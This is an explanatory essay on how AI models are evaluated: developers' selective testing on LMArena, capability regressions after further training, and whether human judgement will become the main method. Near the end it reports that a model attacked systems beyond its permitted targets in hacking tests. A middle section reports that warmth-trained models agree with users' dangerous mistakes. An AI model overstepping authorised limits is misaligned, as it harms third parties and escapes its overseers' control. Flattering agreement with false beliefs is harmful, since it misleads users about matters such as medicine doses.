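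Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". But readers got no notice that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

The released version was not especially weak. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index that combines benchmark results and uses no votes, although the index and the leaderboard cover different models. Meta didn't release the experimental version, so outsiders had no good way to run it on the same benchmarks. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether the changes that won votes also made the model less accurate.

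In January 2026, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also attacked Meta's management of AI in the interview, but his account fits what Arena had found.

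### Private tests and published scores

Soon after the Llama 4 episode, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They analysed data on two million contests and 243 models. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after a Cohere model seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

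"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted private tests by collecting about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asking each unnamed model who had made it. It attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's ranking for models that interpret images. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories. These counts are estimates, because models can be wrong about their own origin.

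Singh and colleagues object that a developer could see all its private scores and publish only the best. LMArena's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, doesn't dispute the count of 27. It says the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It adds that large companies test more because they develop more models. Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

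The two sides still disagree about whether every developer knew of this option. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere first tested private variants for their study, so its nine tests don't settle the question. Arena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing text was not fully clear.

### How much luck can add

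Private testing can raise a published score even when all the variants are equally good, because the highest score tends to belong to the variant that was luckiest in its votes. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then

expected excess = standard error × c

where c is the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes for each variant, and one of 6.3 points to about 3,000.

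| Variants tested | c | Excess with 1,200 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 14 points |

The first ten variants give most of the benefit, an excess of 15 points, and another seventeen add only 5. But the leading models are so close together that 20 undeserved points could move a model up several places.

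Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap and that the difference is statistical noise. Arena is right, but a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. With standard errors of about 11 points, as here, the higher-scoring of two identical copies should score about 6 points too high on average.

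The size of the effect is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena simulated identical models using its own data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table. Luck alone would add 50 points with 20 variants only if the standard error were about 27 points, which means fewer than 200 votes per variant.

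The larger figures therefore require variants that actually differ in their appeal to voters. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* makes this point, arguing that the simulation mixes the effect of finding a better variant with that of finding one that scored well by luck. Arena considers finding a better variant part of what a benchmark should do. Cohere's other experiment probably involved both effects. Cohere entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a somewhat wider gap than chance would usually produce.

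### What fresh votes correct

After a model's release, new voters judge it without knowing how it did in private tests. Their votes contain fresh luck, which is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. If Arena combines old and new votes, then roughly

remaining excess = original excess × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

A model that starts with 1,200 votes and 20 undeserved points would still have about 10 of them after another 1,200 votes, and about 2 after another 10,800. If Arena dropped the old votes, the expected excess would disappear at once. Arena is therefore right that continued voting removes this bias, but a launch gets most of its publicity in the first few days, when there are few new votes.

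Collecting new votes doesn't remove an advantage that comes from matching the voters' taste. Suppose the true scores of 27 model variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The top-scoring variant will then appear about 28 points above the average, with about 14 points due to luck and 14 due to a real difference in appeal. New votes will remove the part due to luck but not the real difference. If that difference comes from longer answers and a warmer tone, new voters with similar taste will reward it too.

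In an early reply to the study, quoted by The Decoder, Arena said that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This defence is fair when the preferences are about tone, but weaker when they are about accuracy, which voters often can't judge.

Other evidence can help separate taste from quality. Willison reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested looking at rankings from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models. These customers choose models for their own work, so style alone is less likely to win them over. But they also care about price, so a model may be popular because it is cheap.

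### Unequal shares of contests and prompts

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared in far more contests than other companies' models. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day in their sample, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from Reka, a small company. They found no sign that Arena was using the method its founders proposed in 2024, which favours pairs of models whose relative strength is most uncertain.

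Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer good answers. Its reweighting of votes may keep the ranking fair despite the uneven exposure, but it doesn't give developers equal access to data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena users send to that model, while one whose model runs on another company's servers could often get only the published data, or ask for 20% of the data on its own model.

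The dispute between Arena and the study over how much data goes to open models is mostly about which models count as open. Arena says the study puts their share at 8.8%, when the true figure is 40.9%. But the study gives 8.9% only for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public but which don't meet the stricter definition. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

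Access to recent prompts could help a developer prepare for future ones. In nearly 200,000 single-message conversations that Cohere received from Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close matches. Since so few prompts recurred, memorising old ones would help a developer little. Learning what kinds of question Arena's users ask, and which styles of answer they like, would probably help more.

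### Models that leave the ranking

Arena also stops showing older models in contests. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models contained only 47. It had retired 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models. These rates are fairly close, and the lack of an accurate list is the clearer failing. In its reply, Arena didn't contest the count and promised to mark retired models.

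Retiring models can distort scores because the prompts change over time. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, one model beat another 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% of the time on a second. If the model that is weaker on the first task is retired before the second becomes common, the ranking won't include the wins it would have had there. Removing one of the four simulated models halfway through changed the final order.

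The ranking can also fail if retiring models leaves two groups with no contests linking them, because the Bradley–Terry formula then has no evidence for comparing one group with the other. Singh and colleagues show that both problems are possible, but they don't measure how far either has moved models in the real ranking.

### Training on Arena conversations

To test whether Arena data gives developers an advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The copies received the same amount of training, but the share of training data from Arena conversations differed. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

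The researchers compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

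The model's win rate against Llama on these 500 prompts rose by 112% in relative terms. Reiter describes this as doubling a model's Arena score, but the same verdicts from live voters would have raised that score by about 200 points.

Arena objects that no people voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation measures how well the test ranks different models, and Frick and colleagues found that ranking models well is a poor guide to the effects of training. The copies may partly have learned to write in a way that GPT-4o rates highly. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps on ArenaHard, but the effect on live votes has not been measured.

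Singh and colleagues believe they have underestimated the benefit of training on Arena data, because some companies may have five to ten times as much of it as the researchers used. But a company that already trains on many similar conversations from its own product might gain less.

The MMLU scores show no general improvement to match the gain on ArenaHard. They are weaker evidence that Arena data did harm, since the score fell 2.1 points with 30% Arena data but only 0.6 with 70%. If the data were damaging the model's knowledge, the larger share should have done more damage.

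### Defences against manipulated votes

Research has shown that dishonest voters can manipulate rankings based on open voting. Arena uses software to block automated voting, limits votes from each internet address and looks for malicious users. It also counts only votes cast before the models' names appear.

In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In January 2026, it began applying its filters more consistently, which changed the rankings very little. This is mildly reassuring, but outsiders can't easily tell how many manipulated votes still get through, because Arena filters its data before publishing it.

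Honest votes can be biased too. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into side-by-side comparisons partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena now adds terms to the ranking formula to correct for both effects.

### Paid by the companies it ranks

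Arena confirms in its *FAQ* that AI laboratories are among its paying customers. This creates a conflict of interest, which TechCrunch points to in its headline, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. The laboratories want high rankings, and Arena needs their business. Arena could favour them without altering any votes, for example by giving them more private tests or showing their models more often.

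Arena responds mainly by being transparent. It publishes its code, part of its data, its policies and a log of changes, and it says the same testing rules apply to every developer. It also has a commercial reason to be fair, because a ranking that customers could buy would soon be worth little to them. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* makes a similar point and adds that even the appearance of bias could damage the business.

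But outsiders can't use the published code to check who received private tests, why a model appeared more often or which votes Arena removed. Arena doesn't always explain changes in its log either. In July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 in four rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards, and gave no reason in the entry. None of this shows that Arena has favoured a customer. An independent auditor with access to the private tests and the unfiltered votes could check far more than the public can.

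### The rules in October 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the testing rules as of late October 2026. A developer can test an unreleased model under an anonymous label. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes, shares the results and conversation data privately with the developer, and then removes the model. The developer can withdraw it sooner. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score.

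These rules follow some of the recommendations that Singh and colleagues made in 2025:

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Private results remain private |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Developers may test several, with no fixed limit beyond Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas; reasons for retirement include loss of public access, a newer version, or cheaper and better rivals |
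| Show the pairs whose relative strength is most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for ranking integrity and user experience |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has also introduced a label for scores that rely on private tests. In its 2025 reply, it proposed to call such a score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Since September 2025, it has applied a "preliminary" label to any model that it tested anonymously before release. This label covers more models, but the current policy requires only "enough fresh votes" and doesn't specify how many, or whether Arena later drops the earlier votes.

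Other rules address what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a public score before its model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. It must also announce that the model will be publicly available within two weeks of the score, and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it.

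A developer can also change a model's style without retraining it by giving it standing instructions (a system prompt). The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed developers of public models to choose a system prompt for the test. The October version omits that permission but doesn't forbid the practice.

A developer can still test many variants, pick the one that voters like best and release it to everyone. The score will then apply to the model that customers get, unlike Llama 4 Maverick's score in April 2025.

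## Improving one capability while others get worse

The variant that voters like best may be worse than its predecessor at something the voters never tried. A capability regression occurs when a later version of a model does worse than an earlier one on some task. The remedy depends on the cause, so a developer has to identify the cause first.

### Four explanations for a drop

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence for it |
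|---|---|---|
| Effort spent elsewhere | The developer put its people, data and computing power into other skills | Work on the neglected skill restores it without harming the others |
| Forgetting | Further training on new tasks damaged an ability the model already had | An earlier copy of the model still has the ability, and mixing old data into the new training preserves it |
| Conflicting objectives | Doing better by one standard makes it harder to do well by another | The drop remains when the developer trains for both, and grows with the weight on the rival goal |
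| Apparent loss | The model behaves differently, and the test counts the new behaviour as failure | The drop disappears with a different prompt, a fairer scoring rule or a better choice of questions |

Suppose the old version of a model gives the right paracetamol limit 95 times out of 100, and the new version only 80 times. The developer could start by reading the 20 failures. If many of them give the limit as the word "eight" and the scoring program accepts only the digit, the model may not have got worse. If the errors are real, the developer can test copies of the model saved during training to find out when they began, then repeat the training with some older data mixed in. If that doesn't help, the developer can check whether the errors increase when training gives more weight to another goal, such as sounding friendly. If several causes act together, each remedy will recover only part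 of the loss.

### GPT-5.2's writing

At a meeting with developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to complaints that GPT-5.2 wrote less readable prose than GPT-4.5. "I think we just screwed that up," he said, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

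It is not obvious why neglecting a skill would make it decline rather than just stop improving. One possible reason is that good prose depends on work done late in training, which a developer has to repeat for each new model. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 as a model for natural conversation and writing. If GPT-5.2 received less of that work than GPT-4.5, it could write worse even if nothing in its training damaged its prose.

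Altman's account deserves some weight because he knows what OpenAI worked on, but he gave no measurements. Heavy training on code could also have caused some forgetting. The other public evidence is mostly users' impressions. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, quotes a blogger who found GPT-5.2's tone flatter, its translations worse and its reading of long documents unreliable. A blind comparison would have been more informative.

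Altman hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5 and said that even models built mainly for coding should write well, so he didn't present the decline as an unavoidable result of improving at code. If he is right, the trade-off between writing and coding comes more from how OpenAI divides its effort than from a limit in the model itself.

### The "alignment tax"

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then train it on much smaller sets of tasks. Because the same parameters serve many abilities, changing them to improve one can damage another. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

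*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case at OpenAI, which used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. During training, however, the model fell behind GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and French-to-English translation. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax", meaning that training only on customers' tasks can make a model worse at others.

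The researchers greatly reduced these losses by continuing some pretraining during RLHF. In simplified form, the model then tried to maximise

RLHF objective + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The constant γ sets the weight of the second term. When γ is zero, the method is ordinary RLHF. When γ is larger, training also rewards the model for continuing to predict general text well. Adding this term didn't lower people's preference for the model's answers, which suggests that forgetting caused most of the decline in other abilities. If the two goals had conflicted strongly, protecting the old abilities should have made people like the answers somewhat less.

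The wrong reward can also produce an alignment tax. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports a case in which preference training lowered a model's score by about 12.3 points on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks. The drop was smaller when different types of request were rewarded differently. Using the same standard for every request may have pushed the model towards full, chatty answers even on tasks that needed short ones.

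### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Much of the recent research on forgetting compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers from a developer, with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained many copies of Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. They varied the training settings and tested the copies on six benchmarks of other abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned the new task. Copies trained with supervised fine-tuning did equally well on the new task only when their scores on the other benchmarks fell much further. The difference was largest in mathematics.

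They studied the reason in a toy experiment, in which a small network had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. For an image of a 4, the network might start by giving "4" a probability of 50%, "0" 2%, the other even digits 8% in total and the odd digits 40%. Reinforcement learning that rewards every even answer can reach perfect accuracy by raising "4" to about 83%, "0" to 3% and the other even digits to 13%. A supervised example that says "0" pushes that answer from 2% towards 100%. Both results are correct, but the supervised one requires a much bigger change to the network.

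The size of this change, measured by KL divergence on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy experiment and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the toy network on supervised examples chosen to keep it as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So the answers a model learns from seem to matter more than the training method.

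Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, in both Llama and Qwen models. They attribute this to training on the model's own answers rather than to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point. This is consistent with *RL's Razor*, which used reinforcement learning without that penalty. Reinforcement learning may be slower, however. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), supervised fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5 3B a science task faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits the model was already using.

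Later work found that reinforcement learning can still cause serious forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five tasks in succession. They chose recent tasks that the model was unlikely to have seen, ranging from medical questions to financial charts. They tested the model on each task straight after it had learned that task, on all five at the end, and on eleven other benchmarks.

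| Training method | Average straight after learning each task | Average on the same tasks at the end | Average on 11 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 59.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO (reinforcement learning) | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO (the researchers' own method) | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

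Both standard forms of reinforcement learning lost more than 10 points on the five tasks, compared with 22 for supervised fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues argue that the usual drift penalty fails because it compares the old and new models only on prompts from the current task. A model can stay close to its old behaviour on charts while changing a lot on medical questions. CPO finds the parameters that changed most during each task and penalises later changes to them, which reduced the loss to about 2 points.

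This was a harder test than training on one task at a time, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The amount of forgetting also depends on what the researchers measure. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning only negligibly reduced instruction-following in a family of reasoning models. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that, in robot-control models, reinforcement learning avoided forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and a method that adjusts few parameters.

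Developers can also mix old data into the new training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), this greatly reduces forgetting and lets a developer train quickly, whereas the alternative, making smaller changes at each step, takes many more steps. If the original data isn't available, a language model can write a substitute. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using both kinds of data to adapt Nemotron 3 Super, whose training data is public. The developer combined some of that data with new answers from the unmodified model, chosen to preserve skills such as chat and reasoning.

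### Warmth against accuracy

Old data helps less when the new goal itself encourages worse answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to make 3,667 model replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on the rewritten replies.

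The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions with checkable answers:

| Questions | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The study's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, but its main analysis puts the average at 7.4 points for questions asked plainly. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. A user who writes "I've had an awful day and my head is splitting. The limit is twelve tablets, isn't it?" does both, and is more likely to get agreement from a warm model than someone who just asks for the limit.

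To test whether forgetting explained the extra errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on MMLU and on GSM8K's maths problems, although Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU and may have forgotten something. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Simply instructing a model to be warm also tended to make it less accurate, though less consistently than training did.

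These checks are good evidence that warmth itself caused most of the problem, but not that every warm model must be inaccurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of kind disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Nobody knows yet how much either approach would reduce the conflict. Commercial developers use more elaborate training than the study did, and messages that combine sadness, a mistaken belief and a factual question may be rare. But the GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a similar fault can reach a widely used product.

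### Approval against variety

Preference training can also make a model's answers less varied. A vote on two answers to one prompt contains no information about whether the model would give the next person the same answer. The usual RLHF objective, which combines a reward with a drift penalty, has an exact ideal solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / λ)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model can produce ten metaphors for time, each with a probability of 10%. Nine have a reward of 1.0, and "time is a river" has a reward of 1.2. If λ is 0.1, the probability of the river metaphor rises to 45%. If λ is 0.05, which weakens the penalty, it rises to 86%. The average reward rises from 1.02 to 1.09 and then to 1.17 as the model's output becomes less varied.

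Training may help a user who asks for one metaphor, but a teacher whose 30 pupils all ask the same model would get about three river metaphors before training and 26 after training with the weaker penalty. Real models do converge in this way. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group were versions of "time is a weaver". That comparison can't show how much preference training contributed, because the models also learn from similar text. A developer who wants variety could reward a set of answers for differing from one another, which pairwise votes on single answers can't do.

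### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a widely shared study, seemed to show that GPT-4 had almost completely lost the ability to identify prime numbers. The researchers asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

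All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any arithmetic. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated the test with 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". Each version would have scored around 50% on a test with as many primes as non-primes, so the apparent collapse was mainly a change in which answer the model guessed.

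The critics made their test harder than one using randomly selected numbers, because they excluded any number with a factor below 30. A model that could recognise 15,000 as composite would have got no credit for it. Their result still undermines the claim that GPT-4 had lost an ability it had in March, but it doesn't prove that the models were wholly unable to tell primes from composites.

The same study reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% on 50 easy coding problems. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which caused the automatic judge to reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the researchers hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. A person copying the code from a chat window would hardly notice the marks, but they could break the product of a company that fed the model's output straight into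 other software.

Both sides agreed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same abilities from the model. A user who doesn't know the new prompt is affected much as if the model had lost the ability.

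### Rising averages and hidden losses

Despite these cases, models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has also risen steadily over successive generations of models. This rise would be unlikely if improving at code usually made models worse at mathematics or reading.

Abilities can also improve or decline together during further training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered all eleven outside benchmark scores that Luo and colleagues measured, while CPO raised eight of them. Skills such as reading a diagram carefully are useful in many tasks, so gaining or losing them will change a model's scores on several tests at once.

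Capabilities can be correlated across models and still trade off within one model. People who run fast also tend to jump far, because fitness helps with both, but a decathlete with ten hours of training a week still has to divide those hours between the two. Similarly, a new model trained with more computing power may beat the old one at nearly everything, even if its developer could have made it a better writer by spending less time on code.

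An average can also hide a large loss. CPO raised the average on the eleven benchmarks from 59.5% to 64.3%, but the score on RealworldQA, a test of spatial understanding in real-world images, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%. The average still rose because the other ten scores increased by a mean of 7.2 points. Someone who relied on the average to choose a model for describing street scenes would get a much worse one. Every other training method in the comparison also lowered the RealworldQA score, so CPO's loss is unlikely to be a fluke.

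Even a single benchmark score is an average over many questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's score on 467 visual puzzles rose by about two points between March and June, but the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved. An index built from benchmarks also misses abilities that its benchmarks don't cover. Much of what makes prose pleasant to read can't be checked against an answer key, so GPT-5.2's writing could get worse without lowering such an index.

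### How common are lasting trade-offs?

Temporary regressions seem to be common. They appear in laboratory experiments whenever researchers train a model narrowly enough, and also in released products. Grok 4.1, for example, had low factual accuracy, which later versions improved. Launch announcements are a poor guide to regressions because companies choose what to promote. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2, it concentrated on spreadsheets, presentations, tools and code, and said little about writing.

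Lasting trade-offs between broad abilities, such as coding and reading comprehension, are probably much rarer. Developers can recover a neglected skill by working on it, and mixing old data into the training prevents much of the forgetting. The experiments with the largest losses mostly train small models on one task or a few, while a large developer can train on many skills together. The percentages in those experiments are therefore not forecasts for leading products.

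Trade-offs are more likely to last when two qualities compete within the same answer. A reply can't be both very short and complete, and a model that always gives the most popular metaphor can't also be varied. The developer then has to decide how much of each quality it wants, or let users choose, and a higher overall score won't show which balance is right. Warmth and accuracy are less strictly opposed, since a good doctor can comfort a patient and still correct a dangerous mistake.

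### Testing for regressions

Software engineers run a fixed set of tests after every change to check that nothing has broken. Developers can do the same with language models:

1. Before training, choose questions for every ability that matters, including ones the new version isn't meant to improve.
2. Run the old and new versions with the same prompts, settings and scoring. Ask each question several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.
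3. Compare the versions question by question and group by group, as well as in total.
4. Read the answers that got worse, and repeat any suspicious result on new questions.
5. Block the release if an important group falls by more than a limit set in advance.

Comparing individual questions reveals much more than comparing totals. Suppose the old version answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new version fails 40 of those but gets 46 others right, for a total of 856. If b is the number of answers that got worse and c the number that got better, a simple test of whether the difference exceeds chance is

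z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. For the whole set, z is about −0.65, so there is no clear change. But suppose 60 of the questions are about medicine doses, and the new version got 12 of these wrong that the old one got right, while correcting only 2. For that group, z is 2.7 and accuracy has fallen by 17 points, even though accuracy on the whole set has risen by 0.6 points.

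A developer who checks many groups will also get false alarms. If none of 50 groups had really changed, one or two would probably still appear significantly worse by chance, so new questions are needed to confirm a loss. In small groups, it is easy to miss a real loss. If only five answers changed and all five got worse, the loss might not count as significant, because chance alone would move all five in the same direction about one time in sixteen.

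The test questions should reflect past failures. Four of the five warm models would have passed a check that used only MMLU and GSM8K, so the set should include questions from users who are upset or mistaken. Questions about whether a number is prime should use as many composite numbers as primes, and the developer should score the correctness of code separately from its format. To measure variety, the developer can request a poem with the same prompt 50 times and count the different ideas. To judge writing quality, the developer needs readers to compare samples without knowing which model wrote them.

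Contamination makes fixed questions less useful over time. Evaluators can keep the questions private and regularly replace some, running both versions of the model on every new question to keep the comparison fair. Customers can keep a smaller set drawn from their own work. Chen, Zaharia and Zou recommend that companies monitor any model they depend on, and Search Engine Journal advises people who use ChatGPT for writing to retest their prompts after an update and have an alternative ready.

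## Will human evaluation become the dominant method?

An evaluation method can be dominant in four senses. Researchers and developers may use it most often, trust it over other methods when results conflict, use it to supply the reward in training, or spend the most on it. A method can be dominant in one sense but not another. For example, doctors order far more scans than biopsies, but they usually trust the biopsy when the two disagree about a tumour.

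### The case for human evaluation

When LMArena (2026) announced $150 million of new funding, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, argued that measuring how useful AI really is means putting it "in the hands of real users". One of the investors added that benchmarks alone can't measure progress. Both stand to gain if developers agree, so the argument needs checking. It rests on three premises:

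1. Benchmarks saturate, so they stop separating the best models.
2. Developers build models to serve people.
3. Only people can tell whether a model has served them.

Benchmarks do saturate, sometimes within months. In April 2026, GPT‑5.5 scored 35.4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws in software.

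When models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, developers can write a harder test instead of turning to human judges. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from security flaws of the previous three months. Other benchmarks still left plenty of room for higher scores, since Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro. Human voting has the advantage of no maximum score, but separating two nearly equal models can take hundreds of thousands of votes.

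Developers build models to serve people, but a model also affects people who don't use it. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would go beyond the targets they had permission to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. A user who wanted the task done might have approved of Sol's work, but the owners of the systems it attacked without permission would not have. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs evidence beyond users' approval.

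The claim that only people can tell whether a model has served them well holds for matters of taste, such as whether a bedtime story amused a particular child. It is less convincing for measurable results. Programmers in METR's study believed that AI had made them faster, but their recorded times showed that it had made them slower. Timing people at work is also human evaluation, so the claim supports studies of what people achieve more strongly than it supports preference votes.

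### Professionals as judges

GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from OpenAI, is an unusually thorough attempt to have qualified people judge models. OpenAI presents it as the next step after exam questions and tests of bug-fixing. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). A task might ask for a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides, and typically takes a professional several hours.

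For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled results, and gave reasons for their choice. The blinding wasn't perfect. For instance, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

The best of the seven models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. It did particularly well on layout. GPT-5 was stronger on instructions and calculations, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Telling it to check its files carefully and making some technical changes raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Professionals evidently care about presentation too. This is often reasonable at work, since a client can't use a slide with half its text cut off.

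In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had matched or beaten the experts in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. If professionals graded both rounds in the same way, the best model's loss rate fell from just over 50% to about 15%. OpenAI didn't include GDPval in its results tables for GPT-6 Astra that September.

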